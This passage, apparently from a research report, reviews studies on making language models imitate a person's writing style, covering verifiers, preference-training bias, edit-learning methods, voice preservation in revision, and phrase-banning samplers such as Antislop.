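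The verifier measures the distance between two texts using short sequences of characters and an embedding from a general-purpose sentence encoder. It then compares that distance with the distances between pairs of texts whose authorship is known. It judges that the two texts share an author if the share of same-author pairs that are further apart than they are exceeds the share of different-author pairs that are closer together. On human essays, it was right 97.5 percent of the time.

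In the known pairs, each same-author pair was the first and last 500 words of a single essay, while each different-author pair came from two essays. Two ends of an essay on the French Revolution share names, dates and technical terms as well as a writer, so this verifier can score well on subject matter alone. A continuation will almost always share its opening's subject. With the profile-only prompt, the model chose its own topic and could fail for that reason alone. The jump from 5 to 99 percent is therefore very weak evidence about style.

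The scores also look suspicious because the verifier accepted 97.5 percent of genuine pairs but an even higher share of continuations from four of the five models. As with Sawant's trait scores, this suggests that the measure rewards something other than style, which may well be closeness to the supplied text. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) found that, in conversations, replies from all ten models, base and chat, were closer to the preceding text in both words and meaning than human replies were. For meaning, the gap between model and human replies was about two to four times as large for chat models as for the matching base models. Models tend to stay on the subject more than people do, which helps them with any verifier that is sensitive to content.

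Reinhart and colleagues gave nearly the same task to an older chat version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and counted grammatical features that depend much less on subject matter. By that measure, the chat model's writing was far from the human writer's. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, which used verifiers trained on separate texts by each person, a real opening also lowered verification rates for emails and blogs.

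The scores for one and two paragraphs are harder to dismiss, because the prompt required a new topic. Some of that gain may well come from style. But Jemama and Kumar don't report checking whether the models changed the subject or reused phrases from the paragraphs, and Gemini 3 Pro's copied product reviews show how much reuse can raise a score. A fairer test would compare the output with an essay by the same person on a different subject, and include another person's continuation of the same opening as a control.

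They found one difference that remained even in the best imitations. The models wrote much more predictable prose than the people whose essays they had been shown. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model (here the old GPT-2), averaged 29.5 for the human essays and about 15 or 16 for the models' essays (the paper gives both figures). Around 90 percent of the machine texts scored 20 or lower, compared with about 15 percent of the human ones.

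### Familiar text and the preferences of raters

Why would later training have this effect? Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the people who rate answers. During preference training, raters compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the chat model to earn a high reward. Psychologists have long known that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters share that bias, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x has an extra term:

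r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

The first term is how good the answer really is. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives to the answer, which stands in for familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. The last term is noise. To estimate α, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and found that the raters tended to judge the more probable one more helpful. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

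Even when two answers were equally correct, the more probable one may have been clearer or better organised, in which case part of α measures good judgement rather than bias.

Preference training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. With the biased reward, the best possible chat model π* is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

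Because γ is greater than 1, likely answers become even more probable relative to unlikely ones. If γ is 2, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable. This matters little when one answer is clearly best, but when thousands are about equally good, as with jokes or stories, the model favors the most familiar ones.

Reinhart and colleagues found that base models follow the opening more closely than chat models do. At first sight, the formula predicts the opposite, that exemplars should work better after preference training. The base model's probabilities depend on the whole prompt, so after enough exemplars the target style becomes the familiar one. In the toy example from the start of this report, five exemplars brought the target style to 71 percent. Squaring those odds, as if γ were 2 and applied to whole styles, would raise it to 86 percent.

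But the formula applies to individual texts, which changes the prediction. A loose, varied style spreads its probability over many possible texts, so each one is unlikely. Suppose the exemplars have made the default and the target equally probable, but the target's probability is spread over ten times as many texts. With γ at 2, the default then becomes ten times as probable as the target. On this account, exemplars of a formulaic style should work well, while exemplars of unpredictable human prose should produce either the default or the target's most predictable version. The low perplexity of Jemama and Kumar's imitations fits that prediction, though it doesn't show that raters are the cause.

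### The answering register and the strong centre

Another explanation is that the change happens before preference training, when developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers to instructions. Those answers mostly sound alike, so the model may learn to respond to any request in the register of an answer, even when the request contains a page of film dialogue. If so, the default register should appear before any rater is involved, and an exemplar should have less effect inside a request than as plain text to continue. Some of the Llama continuations that Reinhart and colleagues collected began with a statement that the continuation followed, as we would expect from a model that had learned to answer a request rather than continue a text.

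The Tulu 3 models allow a direct test of when diversity is lost, because their developers released a version from each stage of training. Zhang and colleagues had each version continue poems and measured how much its poems differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4 percent. With an ordinary prompt, the score was 20.8 percent after fine-tuning on example answers and 10.8 percent after preference training. Most of the drop in percentage points came before raters had any influence, though each stage cut diversity by about half. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, at least for these models, but raters' preference for familiar text can't explain the earlier drop.

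*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples can raise or lower a model's diversity towards its target, depending on the model and the dataset. So when fine-tuning narrows a model, the cause is more likely to be the similarity of the example answers than the method itself.

Another possible cause is that the training data has a strong centre, a sort of average written English that any model falls back on. If so, base models should lose an unusual style as readily as chat models do. Reinhart and colleagues' feature counts are evidence against this as the main cause. The predictability gap in base models suggests that it plays some part, although sampling methods that favour likely words could produce a similar gap. Neither result concerns individual voices, so a strong centre could still prevent a base model from writing like one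 particular blogger.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, a method that gives a base model a carefully written system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the prompt) and three fixed question-and-answer examples. With only this prompt, base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B behaved like assistants and scored higher than their fine-tuned counterparts in the paper's evaluation. The paper took this as support for the idea that fine-tuning is superficial and mostly brings out a style the base model already has. Anand and colleagues still cite it as evidence that prompting recovers much of a chat model's surface behaviour.

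The results above suggest that a few examples can't move a chat model away from the assistant style nearly as easily as they can move a base model towards it, which would be unexpected if later training were superficial in every sense. Three examples can make a base model sound like an assistant, but 500 words of a human writer's prose didn't stop GPT-4o from sounding like one. The comparison is loose, since URIAL used 2023 models, aimed at a very common style and judged responses mainly on how good they were as answers. Still, it makes it hard to blame the failures on examples being weak in general.

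### Getting other answers out of a chat model

Zhang and colleagues also use the name Verbalized Sampling for a prompt they designed to get around the narrowing. The user asks for five stories, each with its probability, instead of one. The idea is that the most typical reply to such a request is a spread of different stories. Across poems, stories and jokes, the prompt made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as an ordinary prompt did, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. In the Tulu test, it kept diversity at around 30 percent through the later stages, about two-thirds of the base model's level. Human raters, scoring similarity on a four-point scale, also found the outputs more diverse.

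| Task | One at a time | A list of several | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, just asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that asking for every answer at once did about as well as Verbalized Sampling or better, though it tested this on questions with many short answers, not on prose. Asking for more than one answer may matter more than asking for probabilities.

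More varied plots may not mean a more varied style. Zhang and colleagues print several stories that begin with the words "Without a goodbye". With an ordinary prompt, all three are about a woman named Elara who has vanished, and each includes the phrase "her side of the bed was cold". With Verbalized Sampling, one is about an email from a friend, one about the last star and one about a DJ who collapses at work. These plots have nothing in common, but the star and DJ stories both contain sentences that deny one thing in order to assert another, as does the third Elara story. The star goes out with "no supernova spectacle, just a gentle fade", and the DJ's music stops with "not a final crashing cymbal, but an abrupt, jarring silence". Three examples are too few to prove a pattern, but they show how a score based on meaning can rise while the style stays the same.

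The Tulu models would allow a more direct test. A researcher could give the model from each training stage several samples by one little-known writer, ask for a piece on a new subject, and score it with a verifier that ignores content. If the imitation got worse mainly after training on example answers, the answering register would be the better explanation. A decline mainly after preference training would point to the raters' preferences instead. If even the base model failed, the problem would be in the samples or the training data.

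## Turning examples and edits into a written description

Chat models tend to keep their own register even when the prompt includes a page of someone's prose, but their training has made them good at following instructions, so it may help to turn the prose into an instruction. A model reads a person's samples or corrections and writes a description of the style it infers. Later prompts then include that description, either with the samples or in place of them. The person can also read and correct the description, which she can't do with a style the model infers from examples but doesn't write down.

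### What a description leaves open

Suppose the sample is this paragraph:

> My aunt kept bees for eleven years and never liked them. She liked the hives, which she painted, and she liked telling people she kept bees. When the last colony died she left the boxes where they were, and they are still a very good blue.

A fair description would be: "Plain words. No sentence over fifteen words. First-person narrator. Dry humour, no metaphors. The last sentence is about an object." Now the writer asks for a paragraph about a neighbour's boat. Both of these follow the description completely:

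> My neighbour built a boat in his garage and did not measure the door. He said the boat was finished, which was true. On Sundays he sat in it and read the paper. The anchor hung by the window, next to the rakes.

> My neighbour bought a boat. It leaked. He bought a pump. The pump leaked too. My neighbour said this was normal for boats. It was not normal. The boat sank in June. He kept the pump. It is in my garage.

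The first paragraph could be by the person who wrote about the aunt. The second differs in ways the description doesn't cover. It is a string of jokes at the neighbour's expense, and its sentences average under five words, compared with about eleven in the other two paragraphs. Its narrator also corrects the neighbour, whereas the narrator of the aunt paragraph doesn't comment on her vanity.

But the writer can see what is missing and add two lines: "Vary the length of sentences. The narrator never contradicts anyone." The second boat paragraph now breaks the rules. She can also delete the line about ending on an object if she knows the sample paragraph only happened to end that way, which a model can't infer from a single example. Some other bad paragraph will still satisfy the new description, as Sibley's argument would lead us to expect, so each correction only narrows the range of bad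 paragraphs that fit.

### Learning from corrections

People often correct a writing assistant's drafts anyway, and each correction is evidence of what they want. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general problem called PRELUDE, in which an assistant must infer a user's preferences from past edits and keep the total amount of editing low. The paper's method, CIPHER, repeats five steps.

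1. The user supplies a document, such as an article to summarize.
2. CIPHER finds up to five similar documents from earlier rounds and retrieves the description stored with each.
3. GPT-4 merges these descriptions into a short phrase, then writes a draft with that phrase in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the edits are slight, CIPHER stores the phrase it has just used. Otherwise GPT-4 compares the draft with the edited version, writes a new description of what the user seems to want, and CIPHER stores that.

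Gao and colleagues also used GPT-4 to simulate the user, giving it a hidden preference for each of five kinds of document to summarize and four kinds of notes to turn into emails. The preference for Wikipedia pages, for example, was "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The table shows how many tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs.

| What the assistant had in its prompt | Summaries | Emails |
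|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description based on all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five past edits of similar documents | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| The same, with an instruction to infer the preference first | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| CIPHER's description | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third for summaries and two-thirds for emails. It also used far fewer tokens than prompts that included past edits, since a phrase is much shorter than five drafts and their revisions. Using a single description for every kind of document made summaries worse than using no description, probably because no single description fits a user who wants a fairy tale for one article and bullet points for the next.

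Descriptions beat raw material most clearly in this test, but the test favoured them. The hidden preferences were short lists of named features, so a few words could capture each one completely. A real person's habits may not fit into a phrase, and CIPHER would probably discard unusual ones anyway, because its prompt specifies a short phrase and only preferences that are "widely used". The raw material was also in before-and-after pairs, which are harder to learn from than finished samples.

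Even so, CIPHER's drafts needed about five times as much editing as drafts written with the true preference. When Gao and colleagues looked at failures in the summaries, the most common cause was that GPT-4 had misread the edits. It often missed the user's preference for brevity, and sometimes the preference for the second person. Late in one run, the stored description for film reviews was "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity". The hidden preference did include a question-and-answer format, but nothing about whimsy.

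Seven people also compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one based on past edits. They had to judge by a preference they were given, so this confirms that CIPHER's summaries fitted that preference better, but not that anyone would recognise them as their own writing.

### Recording the model's own mistakes

Around the same time, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, argued for changing the model instead of the prompt. Their method, DITTO, fine-tunes a model on fewer than ten texts by one person. It trains the model on pairs, each containing one of those texts and a draft for the same task by the current model or an earlier version of it, and always treats the person's text as the better one.

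In DITTO's user study, 16 people edited emails written by GPT-4, and the edited emails became the examples. DITTO's win rate was 23.9 percentage points higher than with prompts containing examples and 27.9 points higher than with prompts the participants wrote. Prompts containing examples were therefore about four points ahead of participants' own prompts, which is a very small difference with 16 participants. The examples may also have been weak, since edited GPT-4 emails probably keep much of GPT-4's style.

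*Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) moves DITTO's main idea into the prompt. The method starts with seven texts by one person, each paired with the writing task it answers. The model sees some of these pairs and attempts the task from another. Acting as an editor, it then compares its draft with the real text and lists what is wrong with the draft's style and how to fix it. Unless the model judges the draft consistent with the author's style, the draft goes into the prompt, labelled as stylistically inconsistent and followed by the explanation. The model attempts the next task with this longer prompt. After four rounds through the texts, the team uses the version of the prompt that did best on two other texts by the same person.

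Cho and colleagues tested this on ten students, who had written emails and essays on controversial topics, and ten journalists. GPT-4o read five texts by each author and then judged which of two new texts, one by the author and one by the model, was closer in style. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the model's text.

| What was in the prompt | GPT-4o, students | GPT-4o, journalists | Claude 3 Sonnet, students | Claude 3 Sonnet, journalists |
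|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 2.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| General instruction, no samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Samples | 21 | 25.5 | 43.5 | 53.5 |
| Samples and a style guide | 12 | 21.5 | 44 | 51 |
| Samples, failed drafts and explanations | 31 | 28 | 54.5 | 57 |

Cho and colleagues got the general instruction by having a model repeatedly rewrite its own prompt, then keeping the version whose results were closest to the author's texts by style embedding. One they quote begins "Respond with rhetorical devices, simple sentence structures, and easy vocabulary", which would suit thousands of writers. The general instruction never won against the author, though this may be partly because the prompt also made the model write down its thoughts before answering, which may have hurt the style. The result is still a strong reason to keep the samples.

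Adding a style guide to the samples didn't reliably help either. The model made the guide itself by analysing the samples under eight headings, from length to diction, and then wrote with both the samples and the guide in the prompt. Compared with samples alone, GPT-4o did clearly worse with the students and Claude did about the same.

The explanations of failed drafts did help. When Cho and colleagues removed them but kept the drafts, about three-quarters of the gain over plain samples disappeared in the students' texts. This is probably because a style guide describes the author, while these explanations describe how the model's writing differs from the author's. A guide might include "informal" when the model already treats its writing as informal, whereas an explanation can point to the phrase that is too formal.

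One student wrote about a school that read a pupil's public post and prevented a shooting. The student asks whether the school harmed the pupil and answers, "No." With samples in its prompt, GPT-4o wrote, "I hold the firm belief that they were not." With the record of its mistakes, it wrote that expecting privacy was "a bit ironic, don't you think?" The second version is much closer in register, though its knowing tone isn't obviously the student's.

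Cho and colleagues found that a record made with one model was of little use to another, as expected if the record describes the first model's mistakes. With Claude's finished prompt, GPT-4o won 18.3 percent of comparisons with the students, fewer than with samples alone. Claude dropped to 42.5 percent with GPT-4o's prompt. But when one model only wrote the explanations for the other's drafts, the results barely changed. Someone who switches models may therefore have to build the record again.

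The method also failed with smaller models, including GPT-4o mini, which kept writing in the style of the drafts labelled as bad. Failed drafts are risky to include in a prompt because, in the Bayesian picture from the start of this report, every page in the default style makes that style more likely, and only the model's ability to interpret the label counteracts this.

The scores above 50 percent don't show that Claude can pass for these authors. Cho and colleagues chose the ten people in each group whom the judge identified most reliably. Such people probably write more consistently than most, and Gupta and Ishihara found that consistent writers are easier to imitate. Cho's team also suspects that Claude had seen the journalists' articles in training. With the chosen students, the judge picked the right author of two human texts 96.6 percent of the time, but that doesn't show how well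 it judges machine text. The judge also used the same eight headings that the model had used to correct its drafts, so part of the improvement may come from tailoring the drafts to the judge's criteria. No human readers judged the imitations.

Even so, Claude with samples alone had a win rate against DITTO of 74 percent for the students and 86.5 percent for the journalists. DITTO had tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the model's strength. It still suggests that putting a few examples in a large model's prompt may work better than tuning a small model, for someone who can do either.

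### From a style embedding to words

In all these methods, a chat model has to identify the style before it can describe it. *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* instead uses a style embedding to identify the style, then translates the embedding into words.

Real authors don't come with correct descriptions of their style to learn from, so the team started with the descriptions. GPT-4o proposed short instructions such as "Use short, punchy words", and the team removed duplicates, leaving 1,010 instructions in 26 categories. Three language models then answered 300,000 real questions from sites such as Reddit, following one to ten of these instructions each time. This produced 1.8 million answers whose intended style was known.

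The team computed a style embedding for each answer and trained a small network to convert it into input for a language model. The language model, an 8-billion-parameter Ministral whose weights stayed fixed, had to reproduce the original instructions from the embedding alone. A typical output includes "uses minimal supporting explanation, uses antithesis in sentence structure".

In the first test, the decoder recovered the true instructions more accurately than the same Ministral model did when it read the answer itself and described the style. The model's own descriptions matched the true instructions less well than instructions drawn at random from the dataset. Some of the random instructions' advantage may have come from having the right format, but a prompt that specified the format did not close the gap.

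The second test was whether the decoded description worked as a prompt. The team gave Ministral the description and a new question, then measured the distance between the embeddings of the new answer and the original text. For comparison, they gave Ministral the original text and asked it to imitate the style. They tried four versions of that request, including one adapted from *Catch Me If You Can?* and the "emulator" prompt from the start of this report. The table gives the distances for three style embeddings, where a lower number means a closer match. The distances are comparable only within a column.

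| Text to match | What Ministral received | Team's embedding | LUAR | StyleDistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | Description | 26.07 | 6.01 | 6.82 |
| Machine-written | Sample (four prompts) | 35.39 to 102.89 | 8.26 to 9.10 | 8.24 to 11.87 |
| Human-written | Description | 27.73 | 6.33 | 7.47 |
| Human-written | Sample (four prompts) | 35.53 to 42.01 | 9.27 to 9.46 | 8.94 to 10.88 |

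The description came closer than the sample in every comparison. The paper's introduction reports a 12.9 percent improvement for machine-written texts, but its table implies about 26 percent over the best of the sample prompts. For human-written texts, the improvement is 22 percent when measured with the team's embedding. The result for human writing matters more because those answers weren't written to follow a list of instructions. The description also came closer when measured with LUAR and StyleDistance, which were not used to train the decoder, so the decoder's advantage does not come only from writing descriptions that suit the team's embedding.

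This seems to contradict Cho and colleagues, whose general instruction lost every comparison with the author and did far worse than samples. The models may explain the difference. An 8-billion-parameter model can follow "use short, punchy words" but may not be able to infer that instruction from a passage, whereas GPT-4o and Claude can learn more from samples than a general instruction contains. The samples also differed, since Ministral received a single answer, and the human ones averaged 80 words, while Cho and colleagues used several longer texts by the same person. Their instruction also came from a chat model's attempts to improve its own prompt, not from a decoder trained for the purpose.

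No one has yet given a large model several samples, a decoded description, or both, and asked readers which result sounds most like the author. The embedding results don't settle this because they don't include the normal distance between two texts by the same person, so even the description's lower scores may be far from a convincing imitation. The team also tested only answers to online questions, and a list of ten traits may work less well for a story.

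### Corrections saved as rules

In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an email assistant, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, that lets people save and reuse written descriptions of their preferences. It first asks about things like the writer's relationship with the recipient. When the user edits a draft, it asks, "Why did you make this change?" and saves the original wording, the new wording and the reason as a named rule, along with the kind of recipient and occasion. In later emails, a Quick Fix button finds rules that fit the selected passage and offers a revision. Saved rules included "don't be too humble" and "remove the pleasantries".

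This combines a description with an example, which should help when a word is too vague on its own. One participant said "concise" was hard to explain because it didn't simply mean shorter. They had cut back the gratitude in an email to a supervisor, and the saved pair of sentences showed how much gratitude was enough.

Sixteen people tried the system on difficult emails, such as refusing a favour to a friend. They rated its first drafts 5.81 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for drafts from an ordinary Gemini chat, and reported less mental effort. Their first email took about 18 minutes, compared with 15 with Gemini. The next two averaged 9 minutes, and a third of the revisions to those two emails came from Quick Fix.

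The saved rules can't explain the better first drafts, because no rules had been saved yet. Those drafts probably improved because the questions led people to give much more information about the situation. The cause of the later time savings is also unclear. Participants always used Gemini first, then wrote three related emails with PersonaMail. They never went back to Gemini, so we don't know how much faster practice alone would have made them. They also rated their own emails, and nobody measured whether the emails resembled their usual writing.

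Yao and colleagues also worry that saved rules could entrench users' habits. Someone who always apologises to senior colleagues may save that habit as a rule and then repeat it with a click. The researchers suggest asking users to review their saved rules from time to time. A user who sees "apologise first" in her list might decide to delete it.

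## Written instructions for prose: keeping a voice and avoiding habits

Few people build up a set of saved rules. Most type a short instruction. Two common ones are to improve a text while keeping the writer's voice, and to avoid some habit typical of model-written text. The first is harder to satisfy and to check, even though the text to revise is itself an example by the right writer on the right subject.

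### "Preserving the author's voice"

In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stories averaged 244 words and included Reddit posts, transcribed oral histories and written recollections. Each model revised every story with three prompts: to improve it while preserving the meaning, to improve it "while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone", and simply to rewrite it.

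Van Nuenen compared the originals with the revisions on 13 features, including function words, vocabulary variety, word length, punctuation, contractions and first-person pronouns. The table gives the average size of the change as Cohen's d, the change divided by a standard deviation, which puts different features on one scale. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve, preserving voice |
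|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

When asked simply to improve the writing, all three models moved all 13 features in the same direction. Vocabulary became 53 percent more varied on one measure, dashes became more than four times as frequent, and contractions fell by 31 percent. One writer's "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying". About two-thirds of the shift remained when the models were asked to preserve the voice.

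The voice prompt reduced the changes in emotion words and word length by about 55 percent, but it reduced the loss of function words and first-person pronouns by only 10 to 15 percent. Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes.

Some of the other measurements don't fit that explanation. The models had been removing contractions, and under the voice prompt these returned to about their original rate on average, with GPT-5.4 and Claude adding slightly too many. Clauses about actions and perceptions also came back almost completely. But phrases of hindsight such as "looking back", which the models had been adding, still increased by two-thirds as much as before. Perhaps the prompt works better on features that people associate with voice, such as contractions, than on those they rarely do, such as the share of function words.

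With Claude, the voice prompt made the revised stories even more alike than the plain request to improve did. Van Nuenen measured how much the stories differed from one another on 58 features. The effect size for the reduction in that spread was 0.36 with the plain request and 0.65 with the voice prompt. The figures for the other two models hardly changed.

One original ends with the narrator happy to have "made someone's day better!" Claude's voice-preserving version includes "Something inside me shifted" and "Not proud, not accomplished—just genuinely, quietly happy." Van Nuenen chose this example because the change was large, so it isn't typical. But it suggests that Claude took "voice" to mean an expressive, literary voice, which this writer doesn't have.

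The prompt also made two demands that conflict. A run-on sentence can be both a mistake and the way someone tells a story, and the word "improve" gives the model a reason to fix it. A prompt that listed the features to keep might have done better, but van Nuenen didn't test one. Asking for less editing may not be enough. According to van Nuenen, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that even requests for grammar corrections could make essays more formal and less personal. Van Nuenen also had no human editor for comparison, and an editor asked to improve these stories would probably have added commas too.

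### When the writer edits the model

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* reversed the roles by having the model write the draft and the person revise it. Each of the 81 participants chose six kinds of personal writing from a list of eight that included wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. They wrote two alone. For each of the other four, they listed details, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and spent at least two minutes revising it to sound like themselves.

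The team then used LUAR to measure similarity of style. On the tasks where style mattered most to the participants, editing raised the average similarity to their unaided writing from 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered similarity to machine drafts from 0.73 to 0.69. Part of the remaining gap may come from the measurement, because the team had only two unaided texts per person, written for different occasions.

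Participants still rated the edited texts as just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future. Their ratings of the drafts and edited texts correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores (0.24). Participants may have missed the remaining traces of the model, or noticed them and not minded.

Their edits suggest that they missed at least some. The edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts, but participants removed only 23 percent of the 254 em dashes and left nearly every "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding". Each of these words appeared about 20 to 50 times in the drafts but at most once in the participants' unaided texts, which were about a third as long in total.

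Some of the most personal features were mistakes. One participant added two lines containing the typo "anotjer" and a comma with no space after it. This raised the text's similarity to the participant's own writing from 0.57 to 0.80, but with the mistakes corrected it would have reached only 0.70. The same person had left out the space after all six commas in their unaided texts. People are unlikely to put this habit in a style guide, and a model asked to improve the text would probably correct it.

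So a writer who asks a model to keep her voice, and checks the result by reading it, may approve text that is still closer to the model's style than to hers. She can check for em dashes much more reliably by searching for them.

### The em dash in ChatGPT

For a long time, users who told ChatGPT not to use em dashes got them anyway, as Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* describes. OpenAI knew about the problem but had not been able to solve it, according to heise online's *Sam Altman*.

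On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when users ban em dashes in their custom instructions, a settings field whose text ChatGPT receives with every conversation. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* quotes the post. OpenAI added that the change applied only to users who gave this instruction, so ChatGPT would still use em dashes by default. Digital Trends warned that the same instruction in an ordinary message might not work.

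Altman's post gave no figures. In Van Nuenen's experiment, run four months later, GPT-5.4 added dashes to all three main kinds of story when the prompt didn't mention dashes. This is some indirect evidence about the default, and it agrees with OpenAI's statement, but it doesn't show how well the ban works. Testing that would require giving ChatGPT the same requests with the rule in custom instructions, with the rule in the message and with no rule, then counting the dashes, preferably in both long and short conversations.

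A model can follow a rule against dashes most of the time and still seem to ignore it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a text has forty places where a dash would fit and the model uses one in 20 percent of them, for an average of eight dashes. If the instruction lowers the rate to 2 percent, the average falls to 0.8. But the chance that a text has no dashes is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent, so more than half of the texts still break the rule. For nine texts in ten to have no dashes, the rate has to fall below about 0.3 percent.

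ChatGPT's response to the instruction "don't use em dashes" changed in November 2025. The instruction was already clear, so its wording was probably never the problem. Some prompting failures are therefore problems with a particular model, and a later version may follow an instruction that an earlier one ignored. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang et al., 2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of problem, testing whether models can follow instructions that contradict conventions they learned in training.

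### Banning phrases by the thousand

People who dislike the default style usually object to more than one punctuation mark. Wikipedia's volunteer editors maintain a page called "Signs of AI writing" to help one another spot machine-written contributions, and some users paste it into a prompt as a list of things to avoid. But a text can avoid every sign on the page and still have no particular voice.

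Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, made such lists automatically. They had models write stories, then divided the frequency of each word or phrase in the stories by its frequency in human writing. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,500 times as often as people do. Phrases about a heart hammering against someone's ribs were about 1,200 times as common as in human writing. Some habits were nearly universal, such as the use of "flickered", which was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5 percent of the 67 models tested. But the lists were more alike within a family of models than between families, so a list made for one model may fit another badly.

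The paper considers three places to apply a ban, starting with the prompt. Paech and colleagues say that telling a model to avoid certain words has limited effect and may backfire, but they cite earlier work for this and didn't test it themselves.

The second is the point where the model picks each token. The simplest method blocks the first token of each banned phrase, which also blocks other words that start with that token. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning that word also blocks every other word that starts with the token "cat". Banning 8,000 patterns this way lowered the quality of Gemma's stories from about 68 out of 100 to 28.

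The team's own method, the Antislop Sampler, waits until a whole banned phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and picks again. The new probability is

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" is on the list and s is 0.2. The model has written "The art of" and gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99. The ban divides this by 100, which leaves 0.0099. The next candidate, "mural", has only 0.0005. A separate filter excludes any token less than a tenth as probable as the leading one, so "mural" is ruled out and "tapestry" stays. In an ordinary story with several plausible alternatives, one of them would usually replace it.

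At full strength, the sampler removed every banned pattern, and the stories scored slightly higher than Gemma's usual ones. It also removed all sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" from another model's output. However, it slowed text generation by 69 percent with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96 percent with 8,000. The sampler also needs the model's probabilities for alternative tokens, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide.

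The third place is the model's weights. Each time the sampler goes back, it records a token to avoid and some acceptable alternatives. For a story that begins "Once upon a time, Princess", the token to avoid might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia" and "Freya". The team used these records to fine-tune Gemma with a new method, FTPO, and with a standard one, DPO.

| Training | Patterns on the list | Banned patterns removed | Quality of stories (out of 100) | Score for very long stories |
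|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 |

FTPO removed most of the patterns and did little damage to the writing, while DPO removed fewer and did much more damage. FTPO was less effective on Llama 3.3 70B, where it removed 66 percent. Language models did all the scoring, so we don't know whether human readers would agree. GPT-5 judged the stories with criteria that included repetition, which may be why the sampler's output beat Gemma's ordinary stories.

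Bans can also produce new habits. The settings file for the team's software recommends at least two rounds of bans, because other overused phrases can emerge after the first. For example, a model that can't call the princess Elara may start to overuse another name.

### Why dashes are easier than voice

A model can check whether the next token would break a rule against dashes. A rule about voice mostly concerns rates, such as how often a writer uses "the", so the model can't check it one word at a time. The loss of function words that van Nuenen measured only becomes visible over a paragraph or more. The model also has to infer the writer's usual rate from the text it is given, whereas a ban on em dashes sets the same target of zero for every writer.

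Habits that a program can count are also easier to train away. A developer can count the dashes in millions of outputs and reward the model for leaving them out. OpenAI may have solved the problem this way, though Altman didn't explain the method in his post. Rewarding a model for preserving someone's voice requires a judge of voice, and Sawant's tests suggest that good automatic judges are hard to find.

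But an easy rule may achieve very little. Suppose a model describes the railway station from the start of this report like this:

> The station was quiet—not empty, but waiting.

The user bans em dashes and gets "The station was quiet: not empty, but waiting." She bans sentences that deny one thing to assert another, and gets "The station was quiet, as though it were waiting." She bans comparisons, and gets "The quiet station waited." The model followed every rule, but the sentence still has no detail specific to this station. None of the bans would lead the model to add a man under a lamp counting his coins twice. This is Sibley's point about features that can only rule a quality out, and it also applies to a design guide that bans certain fonts and colours.

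### Whether naming a habit encourages it

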